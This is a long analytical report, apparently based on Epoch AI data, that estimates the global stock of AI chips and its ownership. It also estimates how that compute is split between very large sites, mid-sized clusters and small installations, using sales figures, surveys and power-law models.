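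A statement by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provides a check on Epoch AI's model of chip sales. He announced that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation (B200 and B300), not counting sales to China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell GPU separately, so the usual count is 3 million. The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, Huang's numbers come to 11.5 million H100e and the model's to about 10.7 million, or 7% less. The totals are close, but the check is not fully independent because the researchers took Huang's statement into account when they set the Hopper prices.

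Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip designer that also arranges their production. Broadcom had about $20 billion in revenue from AI chips and networking in 2025, probably including about $12 billion from Google's TPUs. TPUs have no market price, so Epoch AI estimates what one costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the price, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Using this method, Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs had a combined capacity of almost 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

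The evidence for the other makers varies:

- **Amazon** disclosed in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Each counts as about two thirds of an H100, so together they have roughly 0.9 million H100e. Epoch AI had previously estimated 2.5 million chips.
- **AMD** sold over $5 billion of AI chips in 2024, by its own account. For most quarters, it does not separate them from its ordinary processors.
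- **Huawei's** sales have to come from outside estimates. For 2025 these range from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to 805,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI uses about 800,000, which is 530,000 H100e.
- **Cambricon**, a smaller Chinese maker, sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, judging by its annual report. Each counts as only about a quarter of an H100.

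Epoch AI leaves out Intel, several startups and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. It thinks these makers together have less than 10% of the world stock. Spending figures are also evidence that no large maker is missing. The market research firm IDC puts worldwide investment in AI infrastructure at $318 billion in 2025, according to a New York Times article quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*. NVIDIA's data-center revenue alone was about $200 billion, and the rest has to cover Google's and Amazon's chips and the servers that hold them.

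### The world stock

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first total in January 2026, at more than 15 million H100e. The later figure of 20.2 million covers all sales through the end of 2025. Most of the increase comes from adding another quarter of sales, not from correcting the first estimate. The 2025 growth rates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also allow a rough calculation of the totals for earlier years:

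| Sold by the end of | H100e |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 1.7 million |
| December 2024 | 6.7 million |
| June 2025 | 12 million |
| September 2025 | 16 million |
| December 2025 | 20.2 million |
| September 2026 | about 40 million (projected) |

The projection starts from the 4.2 million H100e sold in the last quarter of 2025. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the capacity sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, makers sold about 20 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026. The total, including earlier sales, would be 38 million if sales had grown 2-fold a year and 44 million if they had grown 3.3-fold, so the growth rate matters little over this short period.

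Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives a similar result. Li found computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would raise the stock from 16 million in September 2025 to 42 million a year later. The satellite survey's coverage figure implies a stock of about 36 million, but Epoch AI calculates coverage from the same sales data, so this is only a consistency check.

These estimates are all below 49 million, which the total would have reached by September if the earlier trend in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* had continued.

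Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have 90% intervals that extend about a factor of 1.5 either way. For a total of 40 million H100e, that would be 27 to 60 million. The total should be more certain than its parts, because errors for different makers partly cancel out and NVIDIA's sales are both the largest and the best documented. A range of 30 to 50 million is reasonable for September 2026.

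Some of these chips are not yet running. NVIDIA records a sale when it delivers the hardware to its direct customer, often a company that builds servers, and the eventual owner may not switch the chips on for months. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. If it is two quarters, 12 million were.

The delay seems to have shortened for at least one large buyer. CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips), needed about three months to install its chips in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave still had 79,000 GPUs, or 15% of its total, waiting for electricity then.

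The assumed delay affects any comparison of working sites with chips sold. The satellite survey's coverage in March 2026 was 26% of sales through December, but would be about a third of sales through September.

Retired chips affect the total much less. Epoch AI does not subtract them, although it thinks AI chips typically last three to six years. If owners had scrapped every chip sold before 2024, the total at the end of 2025 would be only 8% lower, and the projected total for September 2026 only 4% lower.

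### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Combined with its estimates for other owners, this gives the following breakdown:

| Owner | H100e, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9.3 million | 46% |
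| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies | 1.16 million | 6% |
| All others | 3.3 million | 16% |

The seven named companies own 15.7 million H100e, or 78% of the total. The table counts chips by owner, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rented nearly all their computing from cloud companies, including several in the table.

The New York Times article quoted in *Weekly* puts China's total at 1.16 million "H100-equivalent chips". The actual number of chips is at least twice as high, because Huawei sold about 1.25 million in 2024 and 2025, and NVIDIA sold about a million of its slow H20s in 2024 alone.

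The Chinese figure also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server makers and small Asian cloud companies. The table includes these chips in "all others", and they would make up almost half of that group at the upper end of the estimate. Customs records also suggest a higher Chinese share. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to China.

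The number of chips each hyperscaler bought is uncertain. The research firm Omdia estimated in late 2024 that Microsoft had bought 485,000 NVIDIA AI chips that year, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. But Meta had announced plans to buy 340,000 Hoppers in 2024, about 50% more than Omdia's figure. Errors in the individual figures matter little here, because the limit on small sites depends on the hyperscalers' combined total. NVIDIA's statements to investors help to estimate that total.

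### NVIDIA's customers

NVIDIA tells investors roughly what share of its data-center revenue comes from its largest customers. The company appears to count the final buyer even when the hardware goes through a server maker. It has changed the group of customers from time to time, so the figures are not all comparable:

| Quarter | Customers counted | Share of data-center revenue |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2024 | Cloud providers | about 45% |
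| November 2024–January 2025 | Large cloud providers | about 50% |
| November 2025–January 2026 | Five hyperscalers | slightly over 50% |
| May–July 2026 | Hyperscalers | 54.7% |
| August–October 2026 | Hyperscalers | 55.9% |

Epoch AI assumes that the first two rows exclude Meta, which is not a cloud provider. Meta had roughly another 11% at the time, so the five hyperscalers together had about 60% in January 2025. Their share fell to slightly over 50% a year later, then recovered somewhat.

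The last two rows come from *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). In the latest quarter, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of NVIDIA's $107.6 billion in data-center revenue. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, attributes the other $47.5 billion to neoclouds and AI developers. But the two amounts add up to the total, so the second presumably also includes governments and ordinary companies that buy servers for their own buildings.

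Hyperscalers pay less per chip, so their share of revenue slightly understates their share of the chips. To correct for this, Epoch AI multiplies their share by (1 − hd)/(1 − d), where h is their share of the revenue-weighted market and d is their discount. With half the market and a discount of 5–10%, that raises their share by a factor of 1.03 to 1.06.

NVIDIA's customer mix also leaves out the chips that hyperscalers design themselves. Because of these chips, hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, but only about 60% of the capacity from NVIDIA chips. Broadcom's shipments of one of these chips, the TPU, doubled in one quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That was probably more than 25% of all the capacity sold worldwide in that period.

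In early 2026, Epoch AI expected Anthropic to buy about 1 GW of those TPUs from Google during the year, or roughly 600,000 chips totaling 1.4 million H100e. An owner outside the seven named companies can therefore have a very large amount of computing power.

### A limit on small sites

If the seven named companies kept all their chips in sites above 10,000 H100e, at least 78% of the world stock would be in such sites. The true share would be higher, since some of the other owners also have large sites. More generally:

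share above 10,000 ≥ 0.78 × f

Here f is the fraction of the seven companies' computing capacity in sites above 10,000 H100e. The bound is 70% if f is 90%, and 58% if f is 75%. As long as f is above 59%, the bound is higher than the 46% from the satellite survey.

For f to be that low, the seven companies would need 41% of their capacity, or 6.4 million H100e, in sites of 10,000 H100e or less. That would take at least 640 sites, even if each were exactly at the limit, and more than 2,000 if they averaged 3,000 H100e.

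The argument is weaker for a threshold of 10,000 chips. A site with 10,000 Blackwells has about 25,000 H100e, so about 260 sites of that size could hold the 6.4 million. Companies that serve customers worldwide could plausibly have that many sites.

The limit is much firmer for sites of 1,000 H100e or less. The seven companies would need at least 785 such sites to hold even 5% of their capacity. If they have no more than 5% of their capacity in sites that small, then at most 26% of the world stock is in them.

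### Do large owners use large sites?

SpaceXAI fits the assumption best, since nearly all its computing is at Colossus 1 and 2. Even its much smaller site in Atlanta has about 12,000 GPUs.

Amazon's Trainium2 chips are also highly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Amazon had 714,000 in New Carlisle and 320,000 in Madison County, Mississippi. Together, that is 74% of the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the total was too high, partly because the researchers expected these two sites to have a smaller share. In a model they built from the same evidence, the two sites had only 54% of the chips.

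But Trainium2 makes up less than half of Amazon's AI computing, and most of the rest is NVIDIA hardware. Amazon built the two campuses largely for one customer, Anthropic. It also rents GPUs to thousands of other customers, and may spread those GPUs much more widely.

About half of Oracle's chips are at one known site. Epoch AI estimates that the company bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025 and had about 250,000 at Abilene by September. Some of the other half may not have been installed yet, and the rest went to sites of unknown size.

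Google is the biggest source of uncertainty because it owns a quarter of the world stock. If only half of its capacity were in sites above 10,000 H100e, while the other six companies had all of theirs in such sites, the bound would fall from 78% to about 65%. Much of Google's and Meta's computing does not require tens of thousands of chips in one place. Google has said that about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves many customers with different needs. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 about half of Meta's AI computing was used to choose posts and advertisements for users.

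The same is true for much of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the main AI laboratories at Google and Meta together used less than half of it at the end of 2025. These developers have the most reason to want very large clusters, although they also use many chips to run finished models. If their share keeps growing, as Epoch AI expects, more of the world's computing may move to very large sites.

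Even so, an ordinary data center is not necessarily a small site. Ten thousand recent NVIDIA chips need only about 20 MW, and one of Amazon's ordinary buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. f is therefore probably well above 59%, and values of 80–95% are plausible, though this is a judgment rather than a measurement.

Ownership totals are much less useful for a threshold of 100,000 H100e, because a hyperscaler with a million H100e could have them in two campuses or in fifty data centers of 20,000 each.

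Not all of the remaining 3.3 million H100e are in small sites. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of them, and some neoclouds have clusters of well over 10,000 chips. Many neoclouds also take part in "sovereign AI" projects, in which governments outside the United States promote computing centers that companies usually own. NVIDIA attributed 15% of its data-center revenue to such projects in 2025. If neoclouds own at least half of the 3.3 million, then the other owners in this group, including universities, hospitals, banks and factories, together have at most about 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the world stock at the end of 2025.

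## Installations of fewer than 1,000 chips

Most installations of AI chips are probably very small, such as a workstation under a desk, one server in a hospital basement, or a few racks at a university. Few owners announce them, and they can't be found on satellite images. The evidence comes mainly from surveys of researchers, counts of data centers, and a US government statement about the size of chip orders.

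### Universities

Universities are the best-documented owners of small installations. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some could use 8 to 16. One respondent's college had only a desktop computer with four gaming cards. Just 10% of respondents had access to H100s. Most depended on whatever their institution owned, because 85% had no budget for cloud computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still cites these figures, so there may be little newer data.

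The survey measured how many chips one researcher can use for one project, not how many the institution has. Someone who gets four GPUs at a time may be sharing a cluster of 400. But 41% of respondents could not run a job across several servers of their institution's cluster, so they were limited to the chips in one server. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes a common pattern in which researchers test new methods on a workstation with one GPU, then move to a handful of eight-chip servers shared across the department or university.

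Access to GPUs was unequal among the language-processing researchers at universities and companies who were surveyed in July 2021 for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023). Of the 229 who said how many GPUs they had access to, 62% had fewer than eight, while 15 (6.6%) had more than 100 each. Those 15 had 85.6% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs reported, and the other 214 averaged 7.5. Colleagues may have counted the same shared GPUs, so this is not a distribution of installations, but it is as heavy-tailed as one would expect.

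For whole institutions, the best figures are Australian. Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia*, collected data from nine universities and research organizations as of October 2024:

| Institution | GPUs | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Monash | 490 | mixed, from P4 to H100 |
| CSIRO | 444 | H100 |
| Melbourne | 408 | mostly A100 |
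| Swinburne | 300 | P100, V100 and A100 |
| Adelaide | 200 | A100 |
| UNSW Sydney | 117 | mixed, including H200 |
| Queensland | 114 | mixed, including H100 |
| Sydney | 108 | V100 |
| Western Australia | 38 | mixed, mostly older |

The nine institutions in the table had 2,219 GPUs for more than 6,000 researchers, and each had fewer than 500. An A100 counts as only about a third of an H100e, and the older types count as much less, so the nine probably had around 1,000 H100e in total. By comparison, Eli Lilly's cluster of 1,016 B300s has about 2,300 H100e.

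Judging by these numbers, universities have very little of the world stock, which was about 40 million H100e in September 2026. If research institutions worldwide had 100 times as many GPUs as these nine, each as fast as an H100, they would have 220,000 H100e, or 0.6% of the stock. Even if they had since replaced every GPU with a B300, their share would be only 1.3%. This estimate leaves out the national computing centers, but most of their large machines have more than 1,000 chips.

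Other countries' clusters also vary widely in size. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian system with 20 GPUs in Graz and six in Krems, where the operators can divide one H200 among several users. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) examines an academic cluster with 880 GPUs from four generations. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) reports 87 local clusters at German academic institutions but sorts them by processor cores instead of GPUs. If each of those clusters had as many GPUs as the average Australian institution, the total would be about 21,000, fewer than in one of Meta's clusters of 24,576 H100s.

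### Companies, small clouds and edge sites

There is less evidence on companies. Pilz and Heim (2023) note in *Compute at Scale* that people use "data center" for anything from an office room with a dozen servers to the huge facilities of the technology giants. Most data centers that companies run for themselves are small, typically a tenth the size of one that rents space to many customers. A dozen servers with eight AI chips each would hold 96 chips, but ordinary office servers have no AI chips.

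Some small companies may not need many chips. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, researchers at small companies reported some of the lowest numbers of GPUs but seemed to have the least trouble running their experiments. However, the survey predates the recent AI boom and covers only language processing researchers.

Small cloud companies sometimes disclose exact chip counts. The State of AI Report lists 504 B200s that the Canadian company HIVE runs in Manitoba and a single rack of 72 GB200s at WhiteFiber. HIVE's cluster has fewer than 1,000 chips, but they amount to at least 1,100 H100e, so it passes a threshold of 1,000 H100e. With chips of this generation, 400 to 440 chips, or about six racks of 72, are enough to reach that threshold.

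Edge sites are small data centers near their users, for work where even short delays matter, such as high-speed trading. A large cloud company could in principle spread many AI chips across such sites. Pilz and colleagues expect this to be uncommon, because such companies usually put thousands of AI chips in the same data center even when they mainly run trained models. That seems right, but it isn't based on a count.

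### How many data centers there are

Pilz and Heim made the best-known estimate of the number of data centers, as of July 2023. Their ranges are 70% intervals, and the sizes refer to total power including cooling:

| Power capacity | Data centers worldwide |
|---|---|
| Above 100 MW | 110–225 |
| 10–100 MW | 225–1,100 |
| All above 10 MW | 335–1,325 |
| All above 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 |

Pilz and Heim started with the largest sites, those above 100 MW. They assumed that these included at least 80%, or 67, of the 84 major data centers that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reported between them. They then assumed that China had half as many, which brought the total to about 100, and added more for other companies to reach 140.

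As a check, Pilz and Heim used the industry's electricity consumption of about 45 GW. If sites above 100 MW consumed at most half of that, had an average capacity of 200 MW and ran at half load, there could be at most 225 of them. The estimate for sites between 10 and 100 MW is less certain. Pilz and Heim extrapolated it from the number of larger sites, and an industry expert confirmed only that it was probably the right order of magnitude.

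For small data centers, Pilz and Heim compared three published lists. One had just under 5,000 data centers, but it was unclear whether that included data centers that companies run for themselves. The other two covered mainly facilities that rent out space, with 2,200 and 8,500 entries. If such facilities make up 40% of all data centers, the totals would be 5,500 and 21,250. Pilz and Heim expected all three lists to miss many data centers in China and many small ones that companies run for themselves, which helps explain why their own range goes up to 30,000.

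A 0.1 MW data center could hold about 100 H100e and would fit in a 12-meter shipping container. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the same estimates to put the number of data centers of at least 1 MW, enough for about 1,000 H100e, at 1,325 to 30,000. The lower bound should be 335, because there could be as few as 335 data centers above 10 MW, but the range is too wide to be of much use with either lower bound.

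Few of these buildings are AI sites. Data centers mostly run websites, banking, email and other ordinary services, and Pilz and Heim thought only a small fraction of even the large ones had considerable AI clusters. If each of the world's 30,000 small data centers had one server with eight H100s, the total would be 240,000 H100e, or 0.6% of today's world stock. If one in ten had 300 H100e, the share would be 2.3%. It would reach 22% only if all of them had 300 H100e.

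Newer counts mostly cover large data centers. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025) found that the number of large data centers run by hyperscale companies had doubled in the five years to the end of 2024. Their total capacity had doubled in less than four years, so their average capacity had grown. If most of these 1,136 are above 10 MW, the number of data centers that size across all companies has probably passed the range that Pilz and Heim gave. But the count leaves out universities and company server rooms, so it doesn't help with small installations.

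### The exemption for small chip orders

In January 2025 the US government published a rule that would have required licenses to export advanced AI chips to most countries, with an exemption for small purchases. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the limit at "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs" and said the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were below it, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations.

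The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) limits each buyer to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) per calendar year, however many orders the buyer places. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 has 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP, so the limit allows 1,699 H100s or about 700 B200s.

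The White House gave no figures to support its statement about orders, and it had reason to make the rule seem like a light burden. Still, the claim is plausible, because many organizations buy one or two servers and very few buy tens of thousands of chips.

The share of orders below the limit also shows very little about where the chips are. Suppose 990 of 1,000 orders are for four eight-chip servers each and the other ten are for 50,000 chips each. Then 99% of the orders are below the limit, but they account for only 31,680 of 531,680 chips, or 6%. Orders also don't correspond one-to-one with installations, since a large company can fill one campus with many orders, and Roche's 2,176 chips are spread over two continents.

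The rule could have produced better evidence, because exporters would have had to notify the government of every exempt shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. But the government began rescinding the rule on May 13, 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. That was two days before exporters had to start complying.

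### How many small installations it would take

The table gives the number of small installations needed to hold a given share of the world stock, assuming a total of 40 million H100e. A server with eight H100s has 8 H100e, and one with eight B300s has about 18.

| Share of world stock | H100e | Servers of eight H100s | Servers of eight B300s | Clusters of 500 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 million | 250,000 | 110,000 | 4,000 |
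| 10% | 4 million | 500,000 | 220,000 | 8,000 |
| 20% | 8 million | 1,000,000 | 440,000 | 16,000 |

Chip sales limit how many such servers can exist. Pilz and colleagues cite public estimates that NVIDIA shipped about 500,000 H100s in 2023 and 2 million in 2024. The 2024 chips would fill 250,000 servers, so 5% of the stock would take every H100 shipped that year. Some production estimates are about twice as high, but isolated servers would still need half of the year's H100s. At $25,000 to $32,000 each, 2 million chips alone would have cost $50 to $64 billion, at least half as much as NVIDIA earned from AI computing hardware in the fiscal year to January 2025.

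Larger shares are much less plausible. NVIDIA had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China by October 2025, enough to fill 500,000 servers. Small installations would need all of those servers to hold 10% of the stock, and twice as many to hold 20%. Holding 20% with B300s would require 3.5 million chips, more than the 3 million Blackwells NVIDIA had sold by then. The company has sold many more Blackwells since, but hyperscalers bought over half of its data-center hardware by value in recent quarters.

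Small clusters are a more realistic way to reach 5% than single servers. It would take 4,000 clusters of 500 H100s, each slightly larger than the biggest of the nine Australian institutions' holdings. If there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, between 13% and 40% of them would have to host one. That is a large share, but with newer chips, fewer than 2,000 clusters of 500 would be enough.

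A 20% share looks even less likely given who owns the chips. Universities, hospitals, banks, factories and similar owners probably had at most about 8% of the stock at the end of 2025. Small installations could hold 20% only if the large cloud companies or Chinese owners kept many of their chips in them. This is harder to rule out for Chinese owners, because nobody has publicly located most of the Ascend chips Huawei has sold.

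Installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could hold 5% of AI chips. A share of 10% would be surprising, and 20% is implausible unless some large owners keep far more of their chips in small groups than is known.

### Gaming cards, personal computers and phones

All these figures exclude consumer chips, although gaming cards can also run AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, equate 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s in computing power, or 0.33 H100e per card. Older cards are much slower. Khandelwal and colleagues list the RTX 3090, the most popular gaming card in their survey, at 70 teraFLOPS with 16-bit numbers. An H100 reaches about 990, so an RTX 3090 counts as 0.07 H100e.

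Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, so the total could be large. Nearly all are in homes and offices, one to a computer, and including them would add computing almost entirely to the bottom of the distribution. The table shows three hypothetical cases. The last column shows what would happen to a share of 80% above any threshold:

| Gaming cards in use | H100e | Share of the combined total | An 80% share would become |
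|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million at 0.33 H100e | 6.6 million | 14% | 69% |
| 100 million at 0.07 H100e | 7 million | 15% | 68% |
| 100 million at 0.33 H100e | 33 million | 45% | 44% |

The third case is too high for now because most cards in use are not high-end. But even the first two would add more than twice as much computing power in this size range as the 250,000 servers in the previous calculation.

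Phones and laptops would distort the result even more. Suppose a phone can do 20 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.01 H100e. A billion such phones would total 10 million H100e, a quarter of the world stock of AI chips. Their peak speed overstates what they could do for AI, since a phone has little memory and would soon overheat or drain its battery.

A survey of where AI computing is located can reasonably exclude consumer chips, because millions of people own them separately, use them mostly for other things, and connect them only over slow home networks. Baker and colleagues count chips in many places as one large cluster only if a single organization controls them. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out gaming cards, though they warn that new methods of training over slow connections could make distributed consumer hardware more useful.

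The boundary is less clear in laboratories. Many university researchers use gaming or workstation cards for AI, and the Austrian cluster mixes workstation cards with H200s. Counting these cards would make universities look somewhat larger but hardly change the world total, since 100,000 RTX 3090s equal only about 7,000 H100e.

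## The share of compute above 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 chips

The satellite survey gives a minimum for the compute in large sites, and chip sales give a rough maximum for the compute in small installations. Neither gives much information about mid-sized sites, so combining the two requires a curve to estimate the compute there.

Calculating these shares also requires a world total. At the average computing per megawatt in the September data, the survey's 99 sites have about 16.5 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that this was 46% of deployed capacity on December 3, 2026, which implies a world total of 36 million. Makers had probably sold about 48 million by then, if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year. The difference is a little under four months of deliveries, close to the one-quarter delay that Epoch AI assumes between sale and deployment. The shares below are percentages of the 36 million,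 because chips awaiting deployment are not yet at any site. Unless stated otherwise, they are measured in H100e and count whole sites.

### Floors and ceilings

The first three rows of the table are based on known sites, although the world total is an estimate. The last three rows are inferences.

| Evidence | Above 100,000 | Above 10,000 | Above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites in the survey, at 46% coverage | at least 40% | at least 46% | at least 46% |
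| The same sites, at 30% coverage | at least 26% | at least 30% | at least 30% |
| Smaller sites that are known | at most 98% | at most 99% | just under 100% |
| Inferred from chip ownership | no limit | at least 62–74% | at least 74% |
| Inferred from the survey's gap below 100,000 | at most 86% | no limit | no limit |
| Inferred from chip sales to small owners | no limit | no limit | at least 80%, probably 90% |

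The 40% in the first row assumes that sites above 100,000 H100e still have 88% of the survey's computing, as they did in June. Globaia's copy of the September data suggests that this is about right. In that data, the 14 sites that will stay below 100,000 H100e even when complete have 0.87 million of the 13.94 million H100e in operation, or 6%. Some sites planned to exceed 100,000 were also still below it, such as CoreWeave's in Chester, Virginia, with 88,000. Sites above 100,000 therefore had at most 93% of the computing in September, which would raise the floor only from 40% to 43%.

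The ceilings based on known sites are almost useless, because sites of these sizes must have much more computing than anyone has located. Those 14 sites have 2% of the world's deployed computing, and the known clusters below 10,000 H100e have about 1%.

The ownership row starts from the 78% of computing that seven large companies own and assumes that 80–95% of it is at sites above 10,000 H100e. The 78% is more certain than the totals used to calculate it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that its intervals for different owners partly reflect the same uncertainty about how many chips NVIDIA sold. An error in that number would affect the seven companies and the world total together, so it would largely cancel out in the share. Any error in the assumed 80–95% would carry through to the row's estimate. For sites above 1,000 H100e, the row assumes that the companies keep at most 5% of their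 computing at smaller sites.

Sites above 100,000 H100e had at most about 86% of the world total in June, because sites between 30,000 and 100,000 H100e had about 14%. That 14% includes the estimated 2.5 million H100e that the survey missed.

### A power law with a smallest and a largest size

Suppose that installations follow a power law with tail index a, from a smallest size m to a largest size M. The number of installations near size x is then proportional to x^(-a-1). Each has x H100e, so the computing near that size is proportional to x^(-a). Adding this up from a threshold T to M, and dividing by the same sum from m to M, gives the share of computing above T:

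share above T = (M^(1-a) − T^(1-a)) / (M^(1-a) − m^(1-a))

When a = 1, the formula becomes 0/0, and the share is ln(M/T)/ln(M/m) instead.

A sensible value for m is 8, the number of H100s in one server, and a sensible value for M is 1.5 million, just above the size of Colossus 2. With a = 0.8, M^0.2 is 17.19, 100,000^0.2 is 10 and 8^0.2 is 1.52. The share of compute at sites with more than 100,000 chips is (17.19 − 10)/(17.19 − 1.52), or 46%.

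Two datasets point to an index near 0.8. The TOP500 list has a slope equivalent to 0.78. For the disclosed Hopper clusters in State of AI's index, the standard formula is:

a = n / (sum of ln(x/x_min) over the n largest entries)

Here x_min is the smallest size included, and the standard error is about a/√n. The eight entries with at least 10,000 GPUs give a = 0.79, with a standard error of 0.28. The close agreement is partly luck, because the TOP500 omits most large AI clusters and eight disclosed entries are a very small sample.

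A better check is to calculate how many sites each index implies. If C is chosen so that all installations add up to 36 million H100e, the number above T is:

N(above T) = C × (T^(-a) − M^(-a))

The table shows the results for three values of a. They are illustrations of what a single power law would mean, not measurements.

| | a = 0.6 | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share above 100,000 | 67% | 46% | 22% | at least 40% |
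| Share above 10,000 | 87% | 69% | 41% | at least 46% |
| Share above 1,000 | 95% | 84% | 60% | at least 46% |
| Sites above 750,000 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Sites above 500,000 | 15 | 9 | 4 | at least 6 |
| Sites above 100,000 | 66 | 51 | 28 | at least 24 |
| Sites above 10,000 | 310 | 360 | 290 | unknown |
| Sites above 1,000 | 1,300 | 2,300 | 3,000 | unknown |
| All installations | 23,000 | 109,000 | 370,000 | unknown |

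An index of 1 doesn't fit the known sites. It implies that sites with more than 100,000 H100e hold 8 million H100e in total, but the survey alone has found about 14.5 million there. It also implies only two sites above 750,000 H100e, when there are five.

An index of 0.8 fits the top of the distribution well. It implies five sites above 750,000 with a combined 5.1 million H100e, and the five in the survey have 4.85 million. It also implies 16.5 million at all sites above 100,000, of which the survey would cover almost nine tenths. With an index of 0.6, the total would be 24 million and the survey would be missing 9.5 million, or almost 50 large sites at 200,000 H100e each. That seems too many, because Epoch AI has concentrated on finding this kind of site. Some may well be missing, though, particularly in China, where Globaia counts only three of the 86 sites in the September data.

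Counts of ordinary data centers are a weaker check. At the survey's average, 10,000 H100e need about 9.5 MW, and an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers were above 10 MW in 2023. Few of them had many AI chips, so 360 AI sites of that size would have been a lot at the time. Companies have since built many more data centers and put new chips into old ones, so 360 is possible today.

The curve with a = 0.8 overstates the share of computing in small installations. It puts 16% of the world's computing, or 5.7 million H100e, in installations below 1,000 H100e, while chip sales and ownership suggest that even 10% would be surprising. Starting the curve at 100 H100e instead of 8 would raise the three shares to 49%, 74% and 90%, but it would leave out university servers and other small installations that exist.

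The largest size, M, matters less. Raising it to 2 million would increase the share above 100,000 chips from 46% to 49%. A single hidden site would also have a modest effect. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips may be unaccounted for, and they treat this as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100e at one unknown site would be 3% of the world's deployed computing.

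### Power law or lognormal?

The main alternative to a power law is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of installation sizes follow a bell curve. Mid-sized installations are common, and very small and very large ones are rare. The distribution can look much like a power law among the largest installations, but it has far fewer small ones than a power law does.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a procedure for telling such distributions apart. Their exponent is the tail index plus 1, so a = 0.8 corresponds to 1.8 in their notation. The procedure has three steps:

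1. Choose the smallest size x_min above which a power law fits best, and estimate the exponent from the observations above it. The best x_min is the one that minimizes the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and the fitted curve.
2. Generate many artificial datasets from the fitted power law, fit each one again, and count how often its gap is larger than the gap in the real data. If this happens in at most 10% of cases, reject the power law.
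3. Fit a lognormal to the same observations and compare how probable each curve makes them.

The third step uses the log likelihood ratio R, which is the sum over all observations of ln(probability density under the power law) minus ln(probability density under the lognormal). A positive R favors the power law and a negative R favors the lognormal. But R varies by chance, so Clauset and colleagues compare it with its expected variation and calculate a p-value. If p is large, the sign of R is unreliable and the data don't favor either curve. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) uses the same kind of test for networks and warns against relying on the sign alone.

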